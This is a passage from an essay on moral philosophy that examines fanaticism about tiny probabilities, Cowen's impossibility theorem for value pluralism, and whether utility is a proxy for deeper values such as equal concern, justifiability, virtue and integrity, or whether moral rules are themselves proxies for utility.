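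*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows how a series of attractive steps leads to such a choice. A dying woman has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket with a 99.9% chance of giving her ten years. She accepts, and he offers a hundred years with a probability of about 99.8%. Each trade multiplies the prize by ten and reduces its probability by one part in a thousand. After 50,000 trades, her ticket is good for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years, but the chance that it works is less than 1 in 10²¹, and she dies that night.

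She could have responded in three ways. She could have accepted every trade and agreed that the last ticket is better than the first, which is fanaticism (Beckstead and Thomas call it recklessness). She could have refused at least one trade, no matter how much larger the new prize was, which they call timidity. Or she could have said that each ticket is better than the one before, but the last isn't better than the first.

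Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of how to value uncertain prospects must take one of these positions. Unless the theory is timid, a series of small reductions can lower the probability from certainty to any level above zero, with each prospect better than the one before. If "better than" carries over from step to step, the final prospect is better than the first.

Few philosophers want to deny that "better than" carries over in this way. Huemer repeats a standard argument that someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a little for each exchange and end up with what she started with, but less money. Most of the debate is therefore about whether to refuse some of the devil's trades or accept them all.

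### What refusing costs

The most natural reason to refuse a trade is that value has an upper limit. If ten billion years of happy life are already close to the limit, multiplying them by ten adds almost no value. But an upper limit has odd results even when no probability is small. Beckstead and Thomas describe two bets on a fair coin. The first gives ten billion happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The second gives 10⁸⁰ happy years on heads, and an hour and one second of misery on tails. If both prizes are close enough to the limit, the extra second of misery outweighs the difference in value between them, and the first bet is better.

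Even with a limit on total value, people may still have reason to chase remote possibilities. Suppose that life is wonderful and that, according to the historical record, it always has been. A few far-fetched theories claim that historians forged the record to hide a terrible past. If the record is true, the world is already near the limit, and a benefit to everyone alive adds almost nothing. If the theories are true, there is more room for improvement. An action that helps a few people only if the theories are true may therefore be better than one that helps everyone only if they are false.

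Another way to reject the extreme conclusion is to ignore very small probabilities, but the result then depends on how finely we describe outcomes. Ten happy years could go in countless different ways, and each exact version may be too improbable to count. Beckstead and Thomas fix this by ignoring only the best and worst extremes of a gamble. Their rule still has a sharp threshold, so it implies that saving 10⁸⁰ lives with a probability just below the threshold is no better than saving one life with a probability just above it.

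Wilkinson also gives arguments that don't assume expected value theory, including one about scale. Suppose someone thinks that a one-in-a-million chance of saving enough lives is better than saving one person for certain, but that no such chance is better than saving a thousand people for certain. If we multiply the numbers of lives in the first comparison by a thousand, we get a case of the second kind. Her preference has changed, although the two choices have the same structure and each life counts equally. She could avoid this by holding that a one-in-a-million chance of any prize is never better than a certain benefit, however small. But then, for some pair of probabilities as close together as we like, no prize at the lower probability is better than even a trivial prize at the higher one.

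His most striking argument concerns the distant past. Suppose a woman thinks that a 1% chance of saving lives is never better than saving one life for certain, however many lives the gamble might save. (A real opponent of fanaticism would choose a much smaller probability, but 1% keeps the arithmetic simple.) She cares about the total value of the world, including the past, and is unsure how much value there was in the ancient Indus Valley civilisation. Her uncertainty follows a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve on which extreme values are much more common than on the normal curve. She measures value in lives, and there is a 50% chance that the true value is within 100 lives of the curve's centre.

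She can now compare her options by how likely each is to bring the total up to a given level. The chance of reaching at least the centre of the curve is about 50.3% if she saves one life for certain, and about 50.5% if she takes a 1% chance of saving 10,000 lives. The gamble also has the higher chance at every other level. Wilkinson assumes that an option is better if it has a higher chance of reaching every level, and under that assumption she must now prefer the gamble.

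But suppose archaeologists could tell her exactly how much value the Indus Valley contained. Any figure would add the same amount to every outcome, so she would go back to thinking that the gamble is no better. She therefore prefers the gamble while knowing that she would give up this preference if she learned the figure, whatever it was. Wilkinson finds this more absurd than fanaticism.

The argument works only if the uncertainty is spread very widely. For a probability ε and a guaranteed benefit v, the curve in Wilkinson's example must have a width of at least v/ε. If v is one life and ε is one in a billion, the width must be at least a billion lives. He concedes that people may know enough about ancient history to rule out such a curve. Uncertainty about life on distant planets is a better candidate, because the amounts there could be far larger.

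### What accepting costs

People who accept fanaticism face a similar problem. The St Petersburg gamble pays 2 units with a probability of 1/2, 4 units with a probability of 1/4, 8 units with a probability of 1/8, and so on without end. Each possible prize adds 1 to the expected value, so the expected value is infinite even though every prize is finite. Beckstead and Thomas show that any fanatical theory, whether or not it uses expected values, allows a similar gamble. Given another very plausible principle, that gamble is better than each of its possible results.

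Now imagine two independent gambles of this kind. Before either is played, they are equally good. But once the second has been played, a fanatic would swap its outcome, whatever it was, for the chance to play the first. So the fanatic, too, knows in advance that learning the outcome would change her preference, whatever she learned. This weakens Wilkinson's argument, since his own side has the fault he finds in his opponents. Wilkinson's later paper, *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, defends a related argument against objections from Russell (2023) and Goodsell (2021), and maintains that its premises can be justified.

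Fanatics must also prefer any chance of an infinite good, however small, to any finite good. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a far-future civilisation that is almost sure, correctly, that infinite value is impossible. It could use its resources to build a utopia. If its members were fanatics, they would probably spend nearly everything on research into infinite value instead, and continue even as they grew less confident of success.

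According to a summary of Christian Tarsney's *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, the paper argues that people need not reject fanatical gambles, but it does not argue that they must accept them. Tarsney calls this middle position permissivism. It leaves some preferences incomplete, so a person need not rank the gamble and the sure thing at all.

A critic of utilitarianism can't treat a fanatical result as decisive, because both the fanatic and her opponent have to accept something that looks absurd. This would be true even if they valued knowledge or fairness instead of well-being.

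### Cowen's impossibility theorem

Cowen thinks that all these cases have a common source, and he set it out as a theorem. He considers theories that rank outcomes by weighing different values against each other, and proves that none of them can satisfy four conditions, which he calls axioms:

- **Universal domain.** The theory ranks every possible pair of outcomes.
- **Value of total utility.** More utility makes an outcome better in at least one respect, though perhaps not overall.
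- **Value pluralism.** Several values matter, and no single one can outweigh all the others just by becoming large enough.
- **Nonvanishing value.** However much utility there already is, a large enough addition can still outweigh a small loss of something else.

Suppose we keep adding utility to a world with very little culture or dignity, while holding everything else fixed. The world's overall value rises with each addition because utility counts. But value pluralism implies that some world with much more culture and dignity remains better no matter how much utility we add. The value of that better world is therefore an upper limit on how far the first world's value can rise.

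A rising sequence of real numbers with an upper bound approaches a limit. For any small amount of value, such as 0.1, the sequence eventually comes within that amount of its limit. From then on, all the utility anyone could add is worth less than 0.1. A loss of culture worth 0.1 therefore outweighs all of that added utility, which contradicts the fourth axiom.

A simple function shows what happens. Suppose that an amount of utility U contributes 100U/(U + 1,000) to the value of an outcome.

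| Utility U | Contribution to value | Limit on what more utility can add |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 | 50 |
| 9,000 | 90 | 10 |
| 99,000 | 99 | 1 |
| 999,000 | 99.9 | 0.1 |

If culture contributes up to 60 points, a world with 1,000 units of utility and full culture scores 50 + 60 = 110. A world with no culture always scores less than 100, however many people live in it, so the function avoids the Repugnant Conclusion. A person who maximised expected value on this scale would also refuse even the first press of Hurka's button. At 1,000 units, doubling utility raises its contribution from 50 to only 66.7, and 0.51 × 66.7 is about 34, less than the current 50.

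The drawbacks appear further down the table. At 999,000 units, losing 0.1 points of culture, perhaps one minor museum, outweighs any further gain in well-being, including the relief of any number of people in pain. The value of helping people also depends on who else exists. An extra 10 units are worth about 0.25 points in a world with 1,000 units. If astronomers then discovered a thriving galaxy that brought the total to a million, the same help would be worth about 0.000001 points.

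Diminishing returns alone don't avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. If utility contributed one point for every tenfold increase, each extra unit would add less than the one before, but the total contribution would have no ceiling. Sixty points of culture could outweigh the utility of an enormous population, but not once that utility passed 10⁶⁰ units. A ceiling on utility's contribution protects culture because, near the ceiling, even a huge increase in utility adds almost nothing.

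### Which theories the theorem covers

Utilitarians reject value pluralism and accept the consequences, so they learn nothing new from the theorem. It is more troubling for people who hoped to avoid extreme conclusions by adding other values to well-being. If their theory ranks all outcomes on a single numerical scale and gives utility some weight, either enough utility outweighs the other values or additional utility eventually counts for almost nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that anyone who thinks well-being matters when other things are equal faces the Repugnant Conclusion, even if they aren't a utilitarian. Cowen says that the theories of Immanuel Kant and Robert Nozick avoid the problem because they give utility no weight.

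Cowen's "value pluralism" axiom requires more than having several values. In the W + D model, well-being and fairness both matter. But if W can grow without limit while D can't rise above 10, a large enough W outweighs everything D could contribute, so the theory violates the axiom despite having two values. Someone can therefore accept that well-being can outweigh everything else in an extreme case and still think other things matter.

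The proof doesn't depend on any special feature of well-being either, so replacing utility with a deeper value doesn't avoid the problem if that value adds up in the same way. Suppose a critic decides that utility was a proxy for fairness, and that fairness adds up. Then enough tiny acts of fairness, such as people waiting their turn at a bus stop, will outweigh a great tragedy, unless the value of fairness has a ceiling. Cowen infers that counterexamples of this kind are not "knockdown arguments", and that we should compare theories by how bad their worst implications are.

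The theorem assumes that a single real number can represent the overall value of an outcome. Nebel explores dropping this assumption by giving each life two scores, one for important goods, which might include friendship and knowledge, and one for trivial goods such as mild pleasures. Lives barely worth living score only on the second. To compare populations, we add up each score separately and compare the important totals, using the trivial totals only to break ties. Ten billion excellent lives are then better than any number of lives of muzak and potatoes. Each mild pleasure still adds as much to the trivial total as the last, but no number of them can outweigh an important good.

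Nebel finds this simple ranking too extreme because it implies that even one excellent life is better than any number of mediocre ones. It also brings fanaticism back in a new form. If we calculate expected values for each score separately, even the smallest chance of an important good is better than a guarantee of any amount of mild pleasure.

A more moderate view holds that ten billion excellent lives are better than any number of mediocre lives, but a single excellent life isn't. Nebel shows that this view leads to a contradiction if we can rank all populations and the value of a life doesn't depend on who else exists. Suppose a million mediocre lives are at least as good as one excellent life. Then we can replace excellent lives one at a time, each with a million mediocre ones, without making things worse. After ten billion replacements, 10¹⁶ mediocre lives are at least as good as ten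 billion excellent ones, which the moderate view denies.

Nebel's solution is to give up universal domain. He proposes that a huge population of mediocre lives is never better than a population of excellent ones, but that in some cases the two are incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they aren't equally good. This is close to what Tarsney suggests for gambles, and Cowen had already dismissed it as "a surrender, not a solution". Nebel says that since writing the chapter he has come to seriously doubt whether two outcomes can be incomparable in this way.

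## Which deeper values utility might be standing in for

Anyone who thinks utility is a proxy has to say what it is a proxy for. Cowen's theorem makes this harder, because a deeper value that adds up across people leads to the same extreme conclusions. Most of the candidates philosophers have proposed concern how people should treat one another or what sort of person to be, and are not quantities that add up in this way.

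Few of these philosophers think well-being matters only because of something else. Most think other things matter too, which would make well-being one component of what matters. The hold-fixed test, in which we vary well-being and keep the supposed deeper value constant, supports their view for one person's well-being, but less so for the total across people.

### Equal concern for persons

In *Filosofía política y contemporánea*, the Spanish edition of his introduction to political philosophy, the Canadian philosopher Will Kymlicka separates two reasons for maximising utility. The first is that people matter equally, so each person's interests should get the same weight, and an act that gives them the same weight will be the one that satisfies interests most overall. Maximising is then a by-product of treating people as equals. The second is that we should produce as much well-being as possible.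 On this view, people count equally only because a unit of well-being is worth the same wherever it occurs.

A couple who could raise total well-being by having a child have a moral reason to do so if the goal is to maximise well-being, but not if the goal is to treat people as equals, because the child doesn't yet exist and so can't be treated unequally. Kymlicka thinks only the argument from equality looks like a moral theory, since a duty to maximise for its own sake isn't owed to anybody. *Maximization and equality*, a dissertation on utilitarian replies to Rawls, describes how some utilitarians have tried to reconcile maximising with equal regard for persons.

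In ordinary life, maximising utility often treats people as equals, because most resources do less good the more of them a person has. Fifty pounds could heat a pensioner's home for a week but would make little difference to a banker. Someone who weighs their interests equally will give the money to the pensioner.

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a creature that breaks this pattern, a "utility monster" that always gains far more from what other people give up than they lose. Suppose the monster and 1,000 people have 1,001 loaves between them. A loaf is worth 1 unit to each person, counting everything they lose by going hungry, and 50 units to the monster, however many it has already eaten. If everyone gets one loaf, the total is 1,000 + 50 = 1,050. If the monster eats them all, the total is 50,050. A utilitarian must let the monster eat them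 all, but few people would call that treating the others as equals.

A utilitarian can reply that nobody has counted for more than anybody else. Giving a loaf to one of the people instead would require treating a benefit to the monster as less than a fiftieth as important as an equal benefit to someone else, which looks like unequal concern. Both sides therefore agree that everyone deserves equal concern, but the utilitarian takes this to mean giving equal weight to equal benefits, while the critic thinks each individual has some claim to a share.

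Kymlicka sides with the critic. He argues that equal concern can't mean giving weight to every preference, because some preferences, such as a racist's wish that his neighbours have less, are hostile to other people's equal standing. In *Utilitarianism and beyond* (1982), the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Bernard Williams give a milder example, in which Mr A doesn't want to read a certain book but wants even more strongly that Ms B not read it. If we go by strength of desire, his wish about her reading counts for more than his wish about his own.

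Kymlicka would also disregard a desire for more than one's fair share, which would solve the problem of the utility monster. But this requires an account of fair shares that doesn't depend on utility, and a utilitarian will say there isn't one.

Real people can be in the opposite position to the utility monster. Someone with a severe illness may get less well-being from £1,000 than a healthy neighbour would. A utilitarian should then give the money to the neighbour, but many people think that equal concern requires giving it to the person who is ill.

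To apply the hold-fixed test, imagine a hospital that treats all its patients by the same fair rules for two years. In the second year, a new anaesthetic makes every operation less painful. The hospital treats its patients no more equally than before, but the second year is clearly better. Well-being is therefore not a proxy for equal treatment, and Kymlicka doesn't suggest that it is. Concern for people includes concern for how their lives go.

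Kymlicka's argument does make total well-being secondary. If maximising it was only ever a by-product of treating people as equals, we have no reason to maximise it when doing so conflicts with treating them as equals. That brings Kymlicka closer than most critics to the utility-as-proxy hypothesis, although his claim is about adding up well-being, not about well-being itself.

### What can be justified to each person

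John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), objected that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons". It makes sense to put up with an hour at the dentist to avoid a month of toothache, because the person who has the pain also gets the relief. Rawls thought utilitarians apply the same reasoning to a whole society, where one person may have the pain and another the relief. Sen and Williams compare the individuals in a utilitarian calculation to the petrol tanks in a study of a nation's fuel consumption, where each tank matters only for the amount it adds to the total.

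In most everyday trade-offs, the choice that increases total utility is also one that everyone affected has reason to accept. When a council repairs a street, the residents lose some sleep, but next month the workers move on to another street, and eventually everyone has better roads. In Transplant, the surgeon also increases the total, but nothing compensates the healthy patient he kills.

The philosopher Samuel Scheffler notes that Rawls admired utilitarianism for being systematic, whereas Nozick and Williams did not stress the need for a systematic alternative. Like Rawls, T. M. Scanlon wanted such an alternative. He begins his essay "Contractualism and Utilitarianism", published in Sen and Williams's collection, by asking why utilitarianism attracts people who find its implications unacceptable.

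Scanlon argues that people are drawn to utilitarianism by what he calls philosophical utilitarianism, the thesis that the only fundamental moral facts are facts about individual well-being. This thesis describes what morality is about and doesn't yet tell anyone what to do. It appeals to people because they can easily see that a life can go better or worse, and why anyone would care, but find it much harder to say what further fact could make a harmless lie wrong. Once someone accepts that only well-being counts, and that no individual counts for more than another, maximising the sum seems to follow. Counterexamples alone are therefore unlikely to persuade such a person, and a critic also has to explain what else moral facts could be.

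Scanlon's own explanation is contractualism, which holds that an act is wrong if it breaks rules that nobody could reasonably reject if everyone knew the facts, was under no pressure and wanted to find rules all could agree on. He thinks this captures an ordinary motive, the wish to be able to justify our actions to other people. When he read Peter Singer's article on famine, he was moved by how much good he could do, but he also had what seemed to him a separate thought, that it would be wrong not to help when he would have to give up so little.

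On Scanlon's view, well-being matters morally "not because it is intrinsically valuable" but because any of us could reasonably reject a way of arguing that gave our own well-being no weight. Of the critics discussed here, he says most clearly that something explains the moral importance of well-being. He adds that our desires don't all count in proportion to their strength, because other people can reasonably refuse to take some of them into account.

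Contractualists compare complaints one person at a time. Suppose one policy gives 99 people 10 units of utility each and leaves the hundredth with nothing, while another gives everyone 9. The totals are 990 and 900, so a utilitarian chooses the unequal policy. But the unequal policy would leave the hundredth person 9 units worse off, while the equal policy would leave each of the others only 1 unit worse off, so the hundredth person has by far the strongest complaint. The same reasoning applies to Cowen's Prometheus. Nobody in a slightly uncomfortable chair has as strong a complaint as his, and contractualists don't add the complaints about the chairs together. Contractualism therefore avoids the extreme conclusions that depend on adding up small amounts.

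Contractualism does less well with Transplant. The healthy patient can object that a rule allowing the operation would cost him his life, but each of the other five can say the same about a rule forbidding it. It doesn't help to imagine, as Rawls once suggested, a society in which your enemy will choose your place. Scanlon thinks this is a good way to check whether we are taking everyone's position seriously, but here your enemy would make you the healthy patient if the rule allowed the operation and one of the five if it didn't. To protect the healthy patient, contractualists need a further reason, perhaps that each of us has authority over our own body.

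Utilitarians can reply with an argument from the economist John Harsanyi, which Scanlon discusses at length. Harsanyi held that a principle is impartial if you would choose it without knowing who you were going to be. With an equal chance of being any of the six patients, you would have a 5 in 6 chance of surviving if the surgeon operated and a 1 in 6 chance if he didn't, so all six would choose the operation. This reply is powerful because it starts from what each person could accept and doesn't appeal to total welfare.

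Scanlon responds that Harsanyi has changed the question. A self-interested person who doesn't know her position might gamble on a policy with a high average, even if it leaves a few people in misery, but it doesn't follow that those few would be unreasonable to reject it. This response is convincing when many people gain a little and a few lose a lot, but less so in Transplant, where five people die if the surgeon does nothing.

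Comparing complaints one at a time also has a drawback. Parfit (2003), in *Justifiability to each person*, calls this feature of Scanlon's theory the Individualist Restriction and argues that it could require us to save fewer lives. Suppose a lifeboat can reach only one of two rocks, with one person stranded on the first and five on the second. All six have the same complaint if left to drown, so the crew may have to give everyone an equal chance. Tossing a coin would save three people on average, when the crew could have saved five. In the 1982 essay, Scanlon had left open how numbers might enter into contractualist arguments.

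The libertarian philosopher Dan Moller offers a case without any deaths in *Governing Least*, in a passage reprinted by Econlib. Your son is a well-paid doctor who is careless with money, and you sometimes sort out his receipts. You could divert $1,000 of his money to a charity where it would do more good, and nobody would notice. Moller observes that utilitarians often tell us to make sacrifices but rarely tell us to sacrifice other people, although their theory requires both. Because the sum is modest, a failure to grasp enormous numbers can't explain people's objections.

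One reader replied that everyone accepts some sacrifice of others, because we keep criminal courts even though we know they will convict some innocent people. Contractualists can answer that everybody gains from having courts and runs a small risk of wrongful conviction, so the courts may be justifiable even to those they wrongly convict. The son's case is different because he gets nothing in return for his $1,000.

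Well-being does not seem to be just a proxy for justifiability, because it matters even where there is nothing to justify. Suppose that a landslide in a remote valley, which nobody could have foreseen or prevented, kills either one hiker or a hundred. Nobody has to justify anything to the victims, yet a hundred deaths are still much worse than one. Scanlon can agree, because he is explaining what makes acts wrong, not what makes events bad. But if he agrees, he accepts that well-being and the number of people who lose it matter apart from justifiability.

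Even when we are judging acts, well-being is one of the reasons people have for rejecting a rule, not a sign of justifiability in the way that exam marks are a sign of learning. Contractualism gives a deeper explanation of why well-being bears on right and wrong, but it denies that the total measures how much it does. Rawls's remark about the distinction between persons claims less. One can accept it and still think that each person's gains and losses matter in themselves, without assuming that one person's gain cancels another's loss.

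### Benevolence as one virtue among several

In *Utilitarianism and the Social Nature of Persons*, a doctoral thesis defending utilitarianism, Venkatesh notes that even opponents such as Scanlon and Philippa Foot admitted to being "haunted" by the theory. Foot tried to explain why in "Utilitarianism and the Virtues" (1985). She thought people find utilitarianism compelling because of one simple idea, that preferring the worse of two states of affairs is always wrong. Utilitarians then only have to add that the best state of affairs is the one with the most well-being.

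Foot doubted that "the best state of affairs" has a clear meaning when used this way. In *The Grammar of Goodness*, an interview with Alex Voorhoeve (2009), she recalled that she could not get a firm grasp of such concepts, whereas virtues and vices made sense to her. Voorhoeve explains that Foot wanted to return the phrase to its everyday use, in which a good state of affairs is the kind that a benevolent person should want. Benevolent people want others to be healthy, well fed and safe. On Foot's view, this gives the general welfare a place inside morality as the aim of one virtue, but doesn't make it the standard for judging all the others, such as justice.

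Benevolence and justice seldom conflict, because most ways of helping people don't violate anyone's rights. Foot was active in Oxfam from at least 1948, and a utilitarian would approve of famine relief as much as she did.

Rights against interference can conflict with rights to be helped, as in a pair of cases from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philippa Foot* (2018). You are driving a jeep along the shore as the tide comes in. In Rescue I, you are on your way to save one person when you notice five others in danger, and you can't save both the one and the five. In Rescue II, you can reach the five only by running over someone in the way. Saving the five means that one person dies in both cases, but Foot thought you may do it only in Rescue I, because in Rescue II you would start the events that kill the one. In her view, rights against interference are generally stronger than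 rights to be helped.

She dealt with her most famous case the same way. A runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. The right not to be killed is at stake on both tracks, so it is better to violate it once than five times.

Foot didn't think that the distinction between doing harm and allowing it was enough. A doctor who withholds a drug from a patient, so that he will die and his organs can save five others, hasn't started the illness, but his plan requires the patient's death. If he instead gave the drug to five other patients because there wasn't enough for everyone, he would foresee the death without aiming at it, and Foot thought that permissible. Her account therefore rules out Transplant for two reasons, because the surgeon starts the events that kill his patient and aims at the patient's death.

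A utilitarian may ask what a benevolent person would hope for while watching Rescue II from a distant cliff, unable to intervene. Presumably she would hope that as many people as possible survive. One outcome then seems better in some sense, and Foot has to explain why the driver must not do what a kind onlooker hopes for. Foot can answer that a good onlooker is both just and kind, and need not hope for a killing. But the onlooker isn't doing anything unjust, and it is not obvious why justice should govern her hopes.

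Foot's account of virtue gives utilitarians a second reply. She held that virtues are beneficial, and wrote that communities without justice and charity tend to be "wretched places to live". A utilitarian will take this as an admission that justice matters because it prevents misery. Foot meant only that justice is generally beneficial, and a particular just act may still leave people worse off. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she also denied that morality could simply be derived from the virtues, and was sympathetic to Rawls's and Scanlon's attempts to base rights and duties on an ideal agreement. Her case for the independence of justice therefore depends partly on whether those attempts succeed.

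To apply the hold-fixed test, suppose nobody is in the jeep's way and no one else needs rescuing, so the driver can either save the five or carry on with a pleasant drive. She would violate no right against interference either way, but it matters enormously whether five people drown. Foot would agree. She thought good people care about others' well-being and, separately, about their rights. She also wrote that someone whose charity is limited only by justice is "not less than perfect in charity", so justice restricts what benevolent people do without replacing their reason for doing it. On her view, well-being is a component. If she is right, utilitarianism is false, but well-being is not a proxy for virtue.

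### Goods besides felt happiness

A different objection is that hedonists such as Bentham have misunderstood what makes a life go well. In everyday life, pleasure tends to accompany other good things. Climbers enjoy reaching the top, and people are miserable when they discover that their friends have been lying to them.

Nozick separated pleasure from these other goods with his thought experiment of the experience machine. Scientists stimulate your brain so that you seem to be writing a great novel or making a friend while you float in a tank. You can choose the experiences in advance, and you won't know inside the machine that they aren't real. If an ordinary life contains 70 units of felt happiness and a life in the machine contains 100, Bentham's view implies that you should plug in, and that everyone should if the machines could run themselves.

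Nozick expected his readers to refuse to plug into the experience machine, and gave three reasons. We want to do certain things, not just feel as if we were doing them. We want to be a certain kind of person, and someone floating in a tank is neither brave nor kind. And we want contact with a reality that other people didn't design.

He concluded that "something matters to us in addition to experience". The words "in addition" imply that experience is one component of what matters. The hold-fixed test gives the same result. Imagine two people who spend their whole lives in such machines, so neither achieves anything or learns anything about the world. One has a delightful programme and the other a terrifying one. Nobody would say that it makes no difference which of them you are. Felt happiness also still matters when the other goods are plentiful. A biologist who makes real discoveries is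 better off without migraines, even if she would have made the same discoveries with them.

Utilitarians have a good reply, which is to give up Bentham's account of well-being and keep the rest of the theory. They could say that well-being is the satisfaction of desires, and a woman who wants to write a novel doesn't get what she wants by hallucinating that she has written one. Or they could say that it consists of several goods, including knowledge, achievement and friendship. On either account, life in the machine may contain less well-being than ordinary life, so utilitarianism need not recommend it. Nozick's case is evidence against hedonism, but not against the claim that only well-being makes outcomes good.

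Both repairs have drawbacks. Sen and Williams point out that under a harsh regime, people may lack the courage to want freedom, or the experience to know what they are missing. If well-being is the satisfaction of desires, the regime does such people little harm. One could say instead that a thing has value only if somebody wants it, but that its value doesn't depend on how strongly they want it. But then a freedom that is immensely valuable while someone wants it a little becomes worthless once nobody wants it.

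A list of goods avoids these problems, but a theorist can keep adding to it whenever a new counterexample comes along. Peter Hammond, an economist who contributed to the same collection, extends the idea of utility until it includes whether people had been told the truth. He admits that the result "may bear little relation to individual preferences". If utility includes whatever turns out to matter, it can never come apart from what matters, but then to say that utility matters is to say very little. (Consequentialising does something similar to the ranking of outcomes.)

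Counting goods other than pleasure as part of well-being doesn't help with the other extreme cases either. The five patients in Transplant have friendships and achievements ahead of them as well as pleasures, so the surgeon still produces more well-being by operating. Small achievements also add up, so enough finished crosswords will be worth more than a symphony unless the theorist accepts a ceiling or a ranking like Nebel's.

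### Integrity

Bernard Williams wrote his best-known attack on utilitarianism for *Utilitarianism: For and Against*, a debate with the philosopher J. J. C. Smart. His argument uses two stories, which Venkatesh retells.

George is a newly qualified chemist who can't find work, and his family is suffering for it. A laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons offers him a job. He opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, the job will go to someone who will take the research in a more dangerous direction.

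Jim is visiting a foreign country just after an uprising. An army captain called Pedro is about to execute twenty innocent prisoners as a warning to dissenters. Pedro offers to let nineteen of them go if Jim shoots the other one.

A utilitarian must say that George should take the job and that Jim should shoot, given natural assumptions, such as that the job wouldn't make George so miserable that his family suffered even more. Williams thought the utilitarian was "probably right" about Jim, and he later denied that he had been trying to refute the theory by counterexample, though many readers assume he meant both answers to be wrong.

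Williams objected to how utilitarians reach their answers. He held that each of us is specially responsible for what we do, rather than for what other people do. If Jim refuses, twenty people die because Pedro set out to kill them, and Jim had no such aim. A utilitarian sees only Jim's choice between two outcomes, and treats Pedro's decision as just one cause of the worse one. Similarly, George has built his life around commitments such as his opposition to chemical weapons, but in the calculation that opposition counts only through its effects on well-being, such as the distress he would feel at work. Williams concluded that utilitarians can't make sense of integrity, which depends on the connection between people's actions and their own projects.

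In most lives, utility and integrity support each other. A nurse who is devoted to her patients does more good than one who reconsiders her career every morning, and she is probably happier too. On Venkatesh's reading, Williams's central charge is that a utilitarian can't be devoted to anything in this way, because she must always be ready to drop a project if doing so would produce more utility. This holds even when the change in utility is the result of somebody else's decision.

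Utilitarians usually answer that this confuses the criterion of rightness with a decision procedure. Lives without commitments go badly, so utilitarians can encourage people to form deep commitments without constantly checking whether these still promote utility. Venkatesh applies utilitarianism to dispositions and projects as well as to acts, which allows for such commitments. He also argues that everyone's projects depend on the work of countless other people. If so, it is less strange that other people's needs should count in deciding whether George continues his own projects.

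This reply leaves room for the nurse's devotion, but it doesn't solve George's problem. He knows what will happen if he refuses the job, and he wants to know what would be right. A utilitarian has to tell him that his convictions give him a reason to refuse only insofar as they affect well-being. She may add that if he refuses, his family and the victims of the weapons will suffer so that he can keep a clean conscience.

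Integrity is a poor candidate for a deeper value because, even on Williams's own view, it doesn't always take priority over well-being. Williams thought that saving nineteen lives was probably reason enough for Jim to kill. The hold-fixed test also counts against integrity. Suppose George has two other job offers, both from laboratories whose work he approves of, but only one pays enough to end his family's hardship. He can accept either with his integrity intact, and his family's well-being still gives him a strong reason to prefer the better-paid job.

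Williams didn't quite see integrity as one more component either. If it were simply a good to be weighed with others, George might have to take the job to protect other people's integrity. Suppose that if he refuses, the laboratory will pressure two other chemists, who hate the weapons as much as he does, until they give in. By taking the job, George would betray his own convictions but keep two people from betraying theirs. Counting killings as especially bad led to the same problem in Transplant. For Williams, George's convictions bear on what George should do because they are his, and adding up everyone's integrity leaves this out, just as adding up everyone's well-being does.

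## The opposite hypothesis: common moral rules as proxies for utility

Utilitarians can reverse the proxy argument by proposing that the rules against killing, lying and promise-breaking are only guides to what promotes well-being. If so, the utilitarian verdict on Transplant could be correct even though it looks absurd.

Utility is the deeper value only if it explains why the rules matter and takes priority when it conflicts with them. Some consequentialists accept only the claim that it explains why the rules matter.

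### Common sense as unconscious utilitarianism

In *The Methods of Ethics*, Sidgwick described the morality of common sense as "at least unconsciously Utilitarian". He thought David Hume's account of the virtues made it clear that the traits people praise bring pleasure, directly or indirectly, to somebody. But a trait or rule can be useful without being the most useful one available, so Sidgwick looked for closer agreement between common sense and utilitarianism in the details.

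In one of Sidgwick's examples, someone asks a man how he voted in a secret ballot. Sidgwick explains that a utilitarian may think it right for the man to lie, because the usual objections don't apply. Lies normally harm the people who believe them and weaken trust in what people say. Here it is better if the questioner gets a false answer, and if people stop trusting what others say about their votes, the ballot becomes more secret, so the lie serves the same purpose as the rule against lying.

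Moral codes also vary with circumstances. Sidgwick cites the Scottish philosopher Dugald Stewart, who reported that South Sea Islanders treated theft as a minor offence because they needed little labour to live. Societies with little commerce condemned lending at interest because lenders there usually profited from someone's desperate need. Sidgwick also observed that when people argue about what husbands and wives owe each other, each side usually predicts how its preferred rule would affect human happiness.

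Sidgwick didn't think that people had designed moral rules to promote happiness. The further back he looked, the less people seemed to connect the rules with happiness. He compared common morality to machinery that is only roughly adapted to producing happiness, so utilitarians still had something to correct.

The weak point in his case is the inference that utility explains common moral rules because it agrees with them. Adam Smith agreed with Hume that the traits we approve of are useful, but denied that their usefulness is the main reason we approve of them. We should also expect much of this agreement if well-being and promise-keeping both matter in themselves, because people who cared about well-being at all would have had a reason to drop rules that made life miserable.

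### Rule worship

If the point of a rule is its usefulness, it seems strange to keep it when breaking it would do more good. Smart (1956), in *Extreme and Restricted Utilitarianism*, called keeping the rule in such cases "superstitious rule-worship". He was defending what is now called act utilitarianism, the view that each act's own results determine whether it is right.

Mill compared moral rules to the nautical almanac, a book of astronomical tables that saves sailors from doing long calculations at sea. Smart changed the example to make it more like morality. Suppose the almanac gave a ship's true position in only 99% of cases, while a long calculation always gave it. A sailor in a hurry should use the almanac, but one who had done the calculation and was sure of it would be foolish to follow the almanac when the two disagreed.

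In Smart's moral example, you promise a friend dying on a desert island that you will give his fortune to a jockey club, and nobody else knows about the promise. After your rescue, you realise that a hospital could do more good with the money. Smart argued that you ought to give it to the hospital, although he was fairly sure he himself would keep the promise. He added that if other people somehow found out, they should condemn you.

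This last point depends on Smart's distinction, taken from Sidgwick, between the usefulness of an act and the usefulness of praising or blaming it. If a man in 1938 jumps into a river near Berchtesgaden to save a stranger who turns out to be Adolf Hitler, the rescue has terrible results. We should still praise the rescuer, because people who jump in without calculating usually do a lot of good. Similarly, a utilitarian could think that the surgeon in Transplant acts rightly and still think that everyone should condemn him.

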